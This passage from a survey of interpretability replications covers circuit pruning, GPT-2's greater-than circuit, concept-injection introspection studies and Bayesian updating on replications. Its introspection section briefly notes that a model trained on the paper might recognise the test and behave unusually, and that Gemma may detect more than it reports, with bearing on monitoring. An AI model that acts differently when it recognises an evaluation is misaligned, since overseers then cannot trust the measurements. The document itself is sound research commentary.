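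**Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task.** The researcher changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A model trained on stories has no reason to continue sentences this way, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 components that typically gave the "correct" word a probability above 95%. The real task needed only about ten components, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But pruning is supposed to find a behaviour the model already has, and here it had evidently built one from the model's parts.

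**Pruning changed what some components did.** In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name when the model chose a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word. The head still worked because the name was the only source of information left for it to copy from. In another circuit, a component that had been active on male names in the full model was active on female names after pruning.

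**Some circuits followed a different rule from the model.** In the two-name task, the researcher pruned using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. On those sentences, a circuit can get the answer by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

| Sentence | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
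|---|---|---|
| When Leo fell, Mia helped … | him | him |
| When Leo fell, Peter helped … | him | **her** |

The full model scored 89% on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. The researcher pruned the model 100 times with different seeds and kept the 77 circuits that did well enough on mixed pairs. Many of them scored close to zero on same-gender pairs, so they had picked up the wrong rule.

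Part of the problem may be a step that rescales the model's final activation to a standard size. Suppose a circuit keeps only a tenth of the components that favour "him", and pruning also shrinks the rest of the activation to a tenth. Rescaling then multiplies everything by ten, so the circuit seems to favour "him" as strongly as the full model did. When the researcher fixed the scale at its original value, circuits had to be much larger to perform as well. These circuits also generalised better to same-gender pairs in the larger model but worse in a smaller one, so the correction isn't a complete solution.

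The researcher also ablated components by setting them to zero rather than to their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Another researcher suggested ablating random or deliberately chosen subsets of the components outside the circuit. If those components don't matter, the circuit should work no matter which of them are removed. Removing them all at once tests only one combination, and pruning can find a circuit for which the resulting errors happen to cancel out.

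These results count against the pruning method and leave open whether training weight-sparse models is a good idea. Such models may still have smaller circuits than dense models, but checking this would require repeating the comparison with a pruning method that finds faithful circuits.

### The "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a two-digit number, which should be greater than 11. Hanna and colleagues (2023) traced this behavior to particular MLP neurons that together raise the logits of later years and lower those of earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tested whether circuit tracing, the method Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, would find the same mechanism.

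Goodfire wrote its own version of the method. It trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using features, on GPT-2 small. The transcoder had 49,152 features for each of the 12 layers, or 589,824 in all. From the single prompt about 1711, Goodfire took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten highest-scoring next tokens. It then repeated the original team's analysis on these features, using about 100 prompts with different starting years. For every feature, starting year and possible answer, it calculated:

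contribution = (what the feature adds to the activations) · (the direction that raises that answer's logit)

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A positive contribution makes the answer more likely. If a feature really compares years, the point where its contributions turn positive should move with the starting year.

| Feature | Starting years that activate it | Effect on the answer |
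|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all | Favours years after 12, most strongly after 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | Favours about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | Only 11 | Favours years around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Favours small numbers |
| 399423 | Odd years | Favours even numbers |

Feature 425104 had the most influence on the answer "18". It favours large numbers, but almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Features 461858 and 349410 depend heavily on the starting year but work only within a narrow range, more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. Feature 402486 pushes in the wrong direction for the task. Feature 399423 was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggested that it represents opposites in general.

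Goodfire found that its features broadly resembled the original neurons, but the overall pattern was less clean. One likely reason is that Goodfire chose its features using one prompt, while the original team combined results from many. A feature chosen for its influence after 1711 will tend to favour numbers above about 11, whether or not it compares numbers. Goodfire acknowledges this and suggests that using more prompts might remove some irrelevant features.

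The measurements may also not be comparable. A neuron adds one vector to the model's activations, while a transcoder feature adds a different vector at every later layer. Goodfire summed these vectors before calculating the contributions, and it warns that researchers developed this kind of analysis for ordinary transformers. For several features, the contributions did not match the passages that activated the feature most. Feature 349410, for example, contributed only when the starting year was 11, but in ordinary text it was active before many numbers below 30.

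Goodfire concludes that its results validate the method's ability to find interesting structure. The results do show that the method can find interpretable features for this task without the laborious experiments that the original team needed. But Goodfire hand-picked the features it describes for their clear or interesting interpretations, so these examples can't show how many of the influential features are interpretable. The comparison neither confirms nor refutes the original circuit. Someone could test which description is closer to what GPT-2 does by ablating the neurons and the features in turn and checking which description better predicts the change in the model's answers.

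### Which parts of the claims survived?

| Case | What the second team observed | The proposed mechanism | How far it applies | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | Both reported patterns in single neurons, confirmed by a third team | Both explanations incomplete | The combined explanation fits about half of the networks | Each team wrote its own |
| SAE features | Interpretable features and some successful steering | Similar features hard to tell apart | Steering varies with layer, strength and context | New model, existing open SAEs |
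| Weight-sparse circuits | Smaller circuits, clearly so on two of three tasks | Circuits often unfaithful | Many fail on same-gender names | Training code adapted, pruning code rewritten |
| Greater-than | Features that favour larger numbers | Less clean than the original | Features chosen from one prompt | Written by Goodfire |

The observations held up best, which makes sense because an observation such as "these neurons take only a few values" is close to a direct measurement, while an explanation has to account for much more. In the permutation and weight-sparse cases, the evidence against the explanations also came from tests that the original researchers hadn't run, such as those on the addition networks and the nonsense task.

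None of the four cases was a simple rerun with the original code, model and data, so they provide little evidence about whether published interpretability code reproduces published numbers. They also differ in how directly they test the original claim. The permutation networks take little compute to train, and the later teams could copy the setup closely. The Llama team had to change both the model and the SAEs.

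Cases like these can't establish a replication rate for the field, because researchers don't choose at random which results to repeat. They may choose a result because it is famous, easy to set up or already in doubt, and they may be less likely to write up a replication that finds nothing new. A meaningful rate would need a random sample of published claims, a definition of success fixed in advance and a report on every attempt. The rate would depend heavily on that definition. For example, the original permutation paper counts as a success if others only need to see the same patterns in the neurons, but not if its explanation must also be complete.

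## What happened when others repeated the introspection experiment?

Language models learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts, so a model's convincing description of its own thoughts may not reflect anything inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted known concepts into the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed anything. He concluded that they have some "functional introspective awareness", though it is unreliable. Claude's weights are closed, so every outside replication has extended the experiment to another model. The replications also define success differently, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

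### Planting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey's method, concept injection, is a form of steering. It has four steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and record its activations at one layer just before it answers.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. This leaves a direction for "bread".
3. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model, and ask: "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"
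4. From just before the question until the end of the answer, add the direction to the activations at a chosen strength. Skip this step on control trials.

Another Claude model graded the answers. To pass, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identify the concept correctly. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer from its own text that a thought had been injected.

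Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models never claimed an injection in 100 control trials. In one failed trial, a model injected with "ocean" answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the answers became garbled.

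The 20% is a peak rate, chosen after comparing many settings, which tends to make a result look better than it is, though Lindsey also found some success on several other lists of 50 concepts at the same setting. The samples are also small. If the 20% came from 50 trials, one per concept, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 33%. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

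Lindsey tested two simple explanations, and the results fit neither. The first was that injection made the model say "yes" to everything, but injection didn't change its answers to unrelated questions whose answer is "no". The second was that the model claimed an injection only as a way to talk about the concept. In that case it should have stopped when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept, but it still passed on 18% of 50 trials.

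He acknowledges that the experiment puts models in an unnatural situation and that the mechanism behind their answers could be shallow and narrow. He adds that only the detection and the name of the concept can be checked, so a model may have made up the rest of its answer, such as how the thought "felt". He takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

The paper also lists four criteria for introspection, and readers can easily confuse them with the grading rules. A report must be accurate, depend on the internal state it describes, not rely on the model reading its own output, and come from an internal representation of being in that state. Lindsey concedes that he has only indirect evidence for the last criterion, so a model can pass the grading without meeting all four.

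### Does the effect appear in open models?

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed the timing of the injection. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, using text written in advance. They then removed the steering and asked the model whether there had been an injection, so the only remaining trace was in its stored activations from the first exchange. Their percentages are the probability that the model's next word is "yes", so they aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%, which also requires the model to name the concept.

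At first, the injection had almost no effect. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, these probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. They also converted the model's intermediate activations into word probabilities, and found a strong "yes" signal around layer 60 of 64 that faded in the last few layers. The model's answers to the plain question alone would not have revealed this signal.

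The document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, where accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. Accuracy here means:

accuracy = ½ × (chance of "yes" after an injection + chance of "no" without one)

Llama's score of 37.9% is below the 50% expected from guessing. It means Llama was about 24 percentage points less likely to answer "yes" after an injection than without one, so the injection had a large effect on its answer, but in the wrong direction. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6% with the same document.

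The document may have helped Qwen-32B for reasons other than its factual accuracy. With the document, the model's accuracy rose to 84% when the prompt wrongly claimed that someone had fine-tuned its weights, compared with 70% when the description was correct. Accuracy also reached 84% with a vague question and meaningless filler text. The conference listing for *Latent Introspection* credits "accurate information about AI introspection mechanisms", while another version of the abstract more cautiously describes "a document arguing that AI introspection is possible".

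Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, stayed closer to Lindsey's procedure. They tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B and scored detection separately from naming the concept.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

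These percentages leave out incoherent answers, whereas Lindsey counted them as failures. If only 40% of answers at some setting were coherent, a 12.9% success rate among those would be a success rate of about 5% across all trials.

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if a model could read the injected content, its wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "ship" for "ocean". They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't identify it, and that the steering itself later pushes them towards the right word.

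The wrong guesses alone can't prove this, because a model might read the content on some trials and guess "apple" on the rest. A better test was to stop steering before Qwen began its answer. Qwen then named the concept correctly much less often, which suggests that many of its correct answers had depended on continued steering.

Lederman and Mahowald's control questions also give reasons for caution. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as to claim that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It claimed to have an injected thought more often than that, so they still see a real effect at the better layers.

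### A proposed mechanism

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) investigates how detection works, mainly in Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. It isn't a fully independent replication because Lindsey is one of its authors, but it uses different models, 500 concepts and direct tests of the components involved. Gemma detected about 39% of injections at the chosen setting, with no false alarms.

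In the proposed circuit, "gate" features in the later layers normally push the model towards "No". An injection activates many "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

When the researchers returned the top-ranked gates to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore explain much, but not all, of the effect. The role of the evidence carriers, the other half of the circuit, is harder to confirm because there are hundreds of thousands of them and removing the top-ranked ones had only a modest effect.

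The ability seems to appear after the base model is trained. The researchers tested four successive versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, a model with public training checkpoints. The base version and the version trained to imitate example answers both reported an injection whether or not there was one. The model began to distinguish the two cases only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

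Gemma may also detect more than it reports. At a lower injection strength, removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%. According to the abstract, false positives did not increase meaningfully, but their rate rose from 0% to 7.3%, which matters for anyone interested in using such reports for monitoring.

### Zero successes in 400 trials

An independent researcher found no effect in Llama-3.1-405B, one of the models that Lederman and Mahowald had tested. None of the 400 injection trials met Lindsey's strict standard, and none of the 80 control trials gave a false alarm. The answers were coherent at low injection strengths but didn't mention the concept, and they named it only at high strengths, where they were nonsense.

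The number of trials is consistent with the design:

2 concepts × 5 strengths × 2 prompt set-ups × 20 trials = 400

The design had 20 settings, with 20 trials at each. If the true success rate at one setting were 20%, the chance of seeing no successes there would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. There were also 40 controls for each of the two prompt set-ups, 80 in total.

Pooling all 400 trials assumes the effect should appear equally at every setting, but Lindsey's 20% applied only to the best setting. The table shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on what someone expected.

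| Assumption | Chance of no successes in 400 trials |
|---|---|
| 20% success at every setting | Less than 1 in 10³⁸ |
| 20% success at one setting, none elsewhere | 1.2% |
| 5% success at one setting, none elsewhere | 36% |
| A fifth of concepts always succeed at some setting, the rest never do | 64% |

The last row assumes that the researcher picked two concepts at random, so the chance of missing the good ones twice is 0.8 × 0.8. This is an extreme case, but concepts vary widely. Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never. Twenty trials with one concept give a good estimate for that concept but very little information about others. The researcher used "love" and "all caps", which had worked in Claude, so they weren't a random choice, but they might still be poor choices for Llama.

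The researcher acknowledged this limitation and two others. The experiment used a version of the model compressed to 8-bit numbers to fit on rented hardware, and the compression may have disturbed the activations. The injection code also differed from Anthropic's, and a small difference could matter.

The choice of layer may matter more than any of these. The main experiment injected concepts at layer 84 of 126, two-thirds of the way through the model, to match Lindsey's best layer in Claude. Further tests covered layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results with the same Llama model at layer 30, and their worst between layers 70 and 80. At layer 80, the model named the right concept in 0.7% of coherent answers. At that rate, 400 trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time, and 20 trials about 87% of the time. Lindsey's standard is stricter than naming the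 right concept, so a run of failures in these layers is less surprising than it first appears.

The two results are therefore compatible. The null result is good evidence that Lindsey's method, applied at the same relative depth, doesn't work on this version of Llama with these two concepts. It provides little evidence about layer 30, which the researcher didn't test.

The researcher tentatively drew the broader conclusion that Anthropic's particular training produces the ability. That may still be true of reliable, strict success at the level of Opus, but the results from Gemma, Qwen and OLMo count against it for detection in general.

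### Does injection simply make "yes" more likely?

In a discussion of the null result, a commenter raised another explanation, taken from *Introspection or entropy?*, a study of 14 open-weight models. The explanation has two parts. First, injection makes the model less certain, which shrinks the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no", so a model that would normally answer "no" with confidence sometimes answers "yes". Second, the steering is still on, so it pushes the model to complete "the injected thought is about" with the injected word, an effect the study calls concept leakage.

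The first part exposes a weakness in Lindsey's control questions. Suppose "no" starts 10 logits ahead of "yes" on "Is the Earth flat?" but only 2 ahead on the question about injected thoughts, and injection raises "yes" by 5 logits on both.

| Question | "Yes" minus "no", before and after | Chance of "yes", before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Earth flat? | −10 → −5 | 0.005% → 0.7% |
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −2 → 3 | 12% → 95% |

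The effect on the logits is the same for both questions, but an experimenter who counts answers would see a change only on the second. Lindsey's models never gave false alarms, so their actual starting point must have been lower than 12%. A fair control question needs to start with about the same gap as the detection question.

*Introspection or entropy?* therefore compares the logits directly:

introspection score = shift towards "yes" on the detection question − shift on factual questions

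The average score over all models was 0.013, but individual models ranged from +4.14 in one small Qwen model to −2.83 in Qwen-32B. The reported 95% interval, from −0.14 to +0.16, is too narrow to describe models in general. With 14 models that differ this much, an interval for the average model would have to extend at least 1 above and below the average. The narrow interval presumably comes from counting each combination of concept, layer and strength as a separate result.

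A second test asked about one concept while injecting another, for example asking about "oceans" while injecting "masquerades". No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the question named the injected concept than when it named a different one. This is strong evidence that these models don't recognise the particular concept when they answer yes or no. They could still be detecting the injection, because a model that noticed only that something was wrong would give the same result.

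Other findings are hard to explain by lost certainty alone. Gemma detected some concepts almost every time, but losing certainty can only shrink the gap between "yes" and "no" to zero, not make "yes" the more likely answer. Lederman and Mahowald also found that injection made "yes" less likely on simple questions whose answer is "no", when lost certainty should have made it more likely.

The concept leakage explanation applies to any experiment that keeps steering the model while it answers, including Lindsey's. He requires the model to say it detects a concept before naming it, but this doesn't prevent leakage, because steering can still make the model name the concept afterwards. One of Pearson-Vogel's team objected that their own design avoids the problem because it turns steering off before the model answers. In that design, with the best of 24 prompts, Qwen-32B could still pick out several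 injected concepts from a list of nine. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

In small models, a general push towards "yes" may explain the entire rise in "yes" answers. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) concludes this about the models it tested, but allows that much larger models such as Claude Opus 4 may differ.

### Did the model notice the injection, or only that something was odd?

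Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that some models can tell injected trials from normal ones, but question whether the models are detecting a change to their activations in particular. In Lindsey's experiment, the injected trials were the only unusual ones, so a model could succeed by noticing anything strange.

The researchers added a condition in which they injected nothing and the prompt instead told the model, "You are obsessed with X." Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the ordinary test, but they also labelled many of the no-injection prompts as injections. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell manipulated text from an injection. Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an intervention. The paper's methods section lists five models, but its introduction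 refers to four and its discussion to three, so anyone quoting a success rate across models would need to count the models in the results.

Singh and colleagues argue that Lindsey's detection test can't show that a model represents its own internal state, though they don't claim that models can't introspect. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would also pass the test.

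*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and isn't a direct translation of that change into words. Its task uses fixed text with ten numbered positions, and the model has to say which one received the injection, or "none". A general push towards "yes" can't help the model choose the right position, so this tests detection better than a yes-or-no question does. It still doesn't show whether the model represents its own state in the stronger sense that Singh and colleagues require.

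Both sides can accept the same experimental results but disagree about what should count as introspection, so further replications of the original test won't settle the dispute.

### Which version of the claim still stands?

A model can also identify an injected concept without detecting the injection. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes tests in which researchers supplied the start of the answer, "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and the model predicted only the concept. Nemotron got 93 of 99 right, and Mamba-3, which has a different architecture from most language models, got 49 of 101. The paper points out that this doesn't test whether a model would notice the injection by itself. The 93 of 99 therefore isn't comparable to Lindsey's 20%, which comes from a much harder task.

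| Study | Version of the claim tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude detects an injection, then names it | About 20% at the best setting |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Models detect an earlier injection after steering stops | Yes, but it depends heavily on the prompt |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Detection relies on knowing the concept | Mostly not |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | A specific circuit produces detection | Supported in Gemma |
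| Independent researcher | Llama-3.1-405B meets Lindsey's strict standard | 0 of 400 trials |
| *Introspection or entropy?* | "Yes" depends on the particular concept injected | No significant effect in 14 models |
| Singh and colleagues | Models can tell an injection from a strange prompt | Not reliably |
| *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* | Models can name a concept once given the "yes" | 49 of 101 and 93 of 99 |

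Detection is the best-supported part of the original result. Several teams, using different code and different concepts, have found that some larger open models report an injection far more often when there is one than when there isn't. The models may be detecting a general irregularity, and the detection rate depends on the layer, the injection strength and the wording of the prompt.

The evidence that models can identify the concept is weaker. They name the right one more often than chance, but at least part of this is because steering continues while they answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have the best evidence that some information about the concept remains after steering stops, but their models chose from nine options, which is much easier than naming a concept unaided.

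The gate circuit in Gemma is a serious proposal for the mechanism, with causal evidence behind it, but nobody has shown that Claude uses the same circuit. Separate layers for detection and identification fit Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can do the first without the second.

The claim generalises across model families but not to every model or set-up. Two experiments would help show where it holds. The first would apply Lindsey's strict grading to Llama-3.1-405B at layer 30, using all 50 of his original concepts, to test the null where the effect is most likely to appear. For the second, Anthropic could run the mismatched-concept test and the "obsessed with X" prompt on Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the original claim.

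## How much should a replication change your confidence?

A replication should raise your confidence in a claim if its outcome was more likely with the claim true than with the claim false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after the replication = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of this outcome if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is an artefact

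Odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so 50% confidence means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. The table starts from odds of 1. Its probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for interpretability research.

| Replication | Chance of success if true | Chance of success if an artefact | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
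|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 0.98 | 0.90 | 52% | 17% |
| Reimplementation with a null baseline | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |

For a successful reimplementation, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4, which turns odds of 1 into odds of 4, or 80%. For a failed one, the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, which gives 20%. The null baseline keeps the probability of success low if the claim is false, because an artefact that also appears in random networks now counts as a failure. If 20 out of 100 random networks passed the test, that would be a direct estimate of this probability, 0.20, for this kind of artefact.

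The starting odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. The same successful reimplementation would raise your confidence in a surprising claim from 10% to 31%, and in a well-supported one from 90% to 97%.

### Why a rerun can't expose a flawed design

An artefact can come from a misreported result, where the paper's numbers differ from what the code produces. It can also come from a flawed design, where the code produces the published numbers but they don't mean what the authors think. Suppose a rerun always exposes a misreported result and otherwise succeeds 98% of the time. The 0.90 in the table then implies that about 8% of artefacts are misreported results.

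| | Before | After a successful rerun | After a failed rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 50% | 52% | 17% |
| The design is flawed | 46% | 48% | 15% |
| The result is misreported | 4% | 0% | 68% |

A true claim stays 1.09 times as likely as a flawed design in every column, because rerunning the same code on the same data gives the same output whether or not the interpretation is correct.

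A failed rerun is also weaker evidence against a result if the released code is incomplete. If missing files or settings made 20% of reruns of sound results fail, a failure would lower confidence only to 43%.

### Which outcomes carry the most information?

In the rerun example, failure changes confidence much more than success does. In statistical replications in the social sciences, success often changes confidence more than failure. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated how likely a published effect is to be close to zero. They counted an effect as close to zero if a replication of the same size as the original study would have less than a 5% chance of a significant result in the right direction. The table shows their estimates for original findings with a p-value of 0.05.

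| Field | Chance of a near-zero effect | After a successful replication | After a failed replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 16% | 2% | 21% |
| Experimental social science | 76% | 21% | 82% |

A successful replication is strong evidence that an effect is not near zero, because near-zero effects rarely replicate. Replications often fail even when the effect is real, because many are too small to detect it reliably. One model of replication in experimental economics estimates that a finding with p = 0.05 has only a 25% chance of reaching significance again in a study of the same size. That model predicted the outcomes of 70 real replications slightly better than prediction markets did.

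Many replications neither clearly succeed nor clearly fail. *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors* (2024) describes the replication Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that compares how probable the new result is if the effect resembles the original with how probable it is if there is no effect.

| Effect in the replication | Bayes factor | Confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
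| 0.40 | About 2,100 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 11% |

A replication that finds half the original effect is slight evidence for the claim over no effect. But "no effect" is often the wrong alternative to test against in interpretability, because a flawed method can produce the full effect every time. A Bayes factor of 2,100 over no effect would then rule out chance, but not an artefact of the method.

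A null result is weaker evidence when the sample is small, as in the Llama introspection experiment. For example, you might be 50% confident in a claim and expect no successes if the original result was an artefact. Zero successes in 20 trials would then lower your confidence to about 1% if the claim predicts a 20% success rate, but only to 26% if it predicts 5%. *A Bayes Factor for Replications of ANOVA Results* (2016) cites a reanalysis of a large psychology replication project, in which the replications that gave substantial evidence either way mostly had larger samples.

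### When an extension fails

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" affected the final word only when the researchers did it at that line break.

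*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. It split the claim into three parts.

| Part of the claim | Result in the small models |
|---|---|
| Steering works at only one position | Yes, in all seven combinations |
| That position is the line break | No, it was the last token of the prompt or the one before it |
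| Features for the planned rhyme are active at the line break | Not found |

The success in the top row is weak evidence of planning. Jacopin also injected randomly chosen features, and 25 of 30 had their effect at the last token too. Their effect was far smaller in the two combinations where steering could change the generated text. An injection at the last token acts most directly on the next word, so this pattern is likely whether or not a model plans.

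He also calculates a 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ chance that all seven peaks would fall in the last two positions. This assumes that every position is equally likely, which the results for random features contradict. It also treats the seven results as independent, although they share models and a method of choosing features.

The null result at the line break is stronger. Jacopin replaced all the activations there with those from a nearly identical poem whose third line ended on a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He states that the test could detect an effect of 1.4%, so readers know how large an effect it rules out, though the lines came from only seven pairs of poems. Steering at the line break didn't affect the rhyme, but it was evidently strong enough to change the output, because it made the injected word the first word of the next line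 in 703 of 720 samples.

Jacopin still calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", and he has good reasons. He estimates that the models he tested are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku. He chose features by the words they promote, so he could have missed features that represent a plan another way. The original paper gives no steering strength, and the best value in his tests ranged from 1 to 25. He also cites Hanna and Ameisen (2026), who reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and argue that planning emerges as models grow.

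We can use the updating rule to separate whether a claim is true from how widely it holds. Suppose, again for illustration, an extension succeeds 80% of the time if the claim holds for both models and 5% of the time otherwise.

| | Before | After a successful extension | After a failed extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| True of both models | 25% | 84% | 7% |
| True of the original model only | 25% | 5% | 31% |
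| An artefact | 50% | 11% | 62% |

If the extension to the second model fails, confidence that the claim holds for both models falls from 25% to 7%, but confidence that it holds for the original model falls only from 50% to 38%. The figures in the table apply only if an artefact would rarely appear in the second model. If the method itself causes the artefact, it may well appear there too, and a successful extension would then be much weaker evidence.

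### Replications that aren't independent

Two successful independent reimplementations, each with a ratio of 4, would together give a ratio of 16 and raise confidence from 50% to 94%. You can multiply the ratios like this only if, once you know whether the claim is true, the first success doesn't change the chance of the second. Vu and Faridani make this assumption about an original study and its replication.

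Two replications may not be independent if they share code, data or assumptions. Suppose both teams use the same flawed dataset. If the claim is an artefact and the first team still succeeded, the second team might have a 70% chance of succeeding instead of 20%. The likelihood ratio for the second success is then 0.80 ÷ 0.70 = 1.14, and the two successes raise confidence from 50% to only 82%.

Teams that write all their own code can still share an assumption. For example, concept leakage could affect every introspection experiment that kept steering on during the answer, so a replication that turns steering off before the answer should change your confidence more than another that leaves it on.

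Selective publication causes a different problem, which arises when some attempts go unpublished. Suppose five teams independently try the reimplementation from the first table, and readers learn only that at least one succeeded. The chance of that is almost 100% for a true claim and 67% for an artefact, so confidence rises to 60% instead of 80%. If only one team tried the experiment, journals' preference for successes doesn't matter, because it applies equally to true claims and artefacts and cancels out of the ratio.

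Surprising failures can also be easier to publish, especially for a famous result. If readers learn only that at least one of the five teams failed, their confidence should fall only to 40%, rather than to 20%. So it helps to know how many teams tried.

A newer model's training data may include the paper being replicated, a problem that most sciences don't have. A model trained on the introspection paper could have learned the question about injected thoughts and the expected answers. Trials without an injection would catch a model that always answers "yes", but the model might also recognise the test and behave unusually. Researchers can reduce this risk with new wording and unpublished examples, though each change makes the test less like the original.

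### What justifies generalising from one model to others?

The extension table used an assumed 50% chance that a true claim would also hold for the second model. Researchers have proposed several ways to justify a better estimate.

Trott treats each model as one sample from all the models that different architectures, starting weights and training data could produce. Nobody knows what a representative sample of these would look like, so he asks which properties vary little among closely related models. In his study of Pythia models, he plotted how strongly attention heads attended to the previous token over the course of training. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed previous-token heads slightly earlier, and their attention to the previous token peaked higher.

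This would justify predicting when such heads appear in a tenth seed, but not which layer they appear in. The correlations may be less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. Trott also measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the model's predictions. All his models had similar architectures and the same training data. He chose this easy case deliberately, reasoning that if generalisation is a realistic goal, it should at least work there.

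Trott expects a mechanism to generalise better if it directly helps with predicting the next token. His example is induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. He argues that even if automated tools could analyse every new model, researchers would still need a theory to describe how models differ and which differences matter. For someone interested in one open model, though, testing that model is better than relying on any theory, so the theory is most useful for models that outsiders can't open.

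Hu and colleagues recommend looking for the level of description at which a result stays constant. They cite evidence that circuits' algorithms remain fairly consistent across training and model size, even when different heads carry them out. A researcher could then claim that the algorithm generalises without claiming that the same heads are involved.

Almost any two models match if the description is vague enough. For example, "some heads move information about names" is probably true of every competent language model, so confirming it in a new one is little evidence for a particular mechanism. This is another reason to decide what counts as a match before running the replication.

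*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, under which the link between a mechanism and a behaviour should hold throughout training and in different settings. It points to a study in which researchers trained hundreds of small models and compared their attention patterns with their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Few teams could afford to do the same with large models.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers must first say what kind of claim they are generalising. If a probe can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, those activations contain information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that these activations are the refusal mechanism,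 or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They recommend stating the assumptions under which a result should transfer, so that others can check whether they hold in the new setting. This is sound advice, but there are few ways to check some of these assumptions in language models.

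Claims about how often a method works need different evidence from claims that it can work. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), the Llama replication of Anthropic's work on features, warns against generalising from positive examples. One feature that steers well shows that steering is possible, but not how often it works.

### Is practical usefulness test enough?

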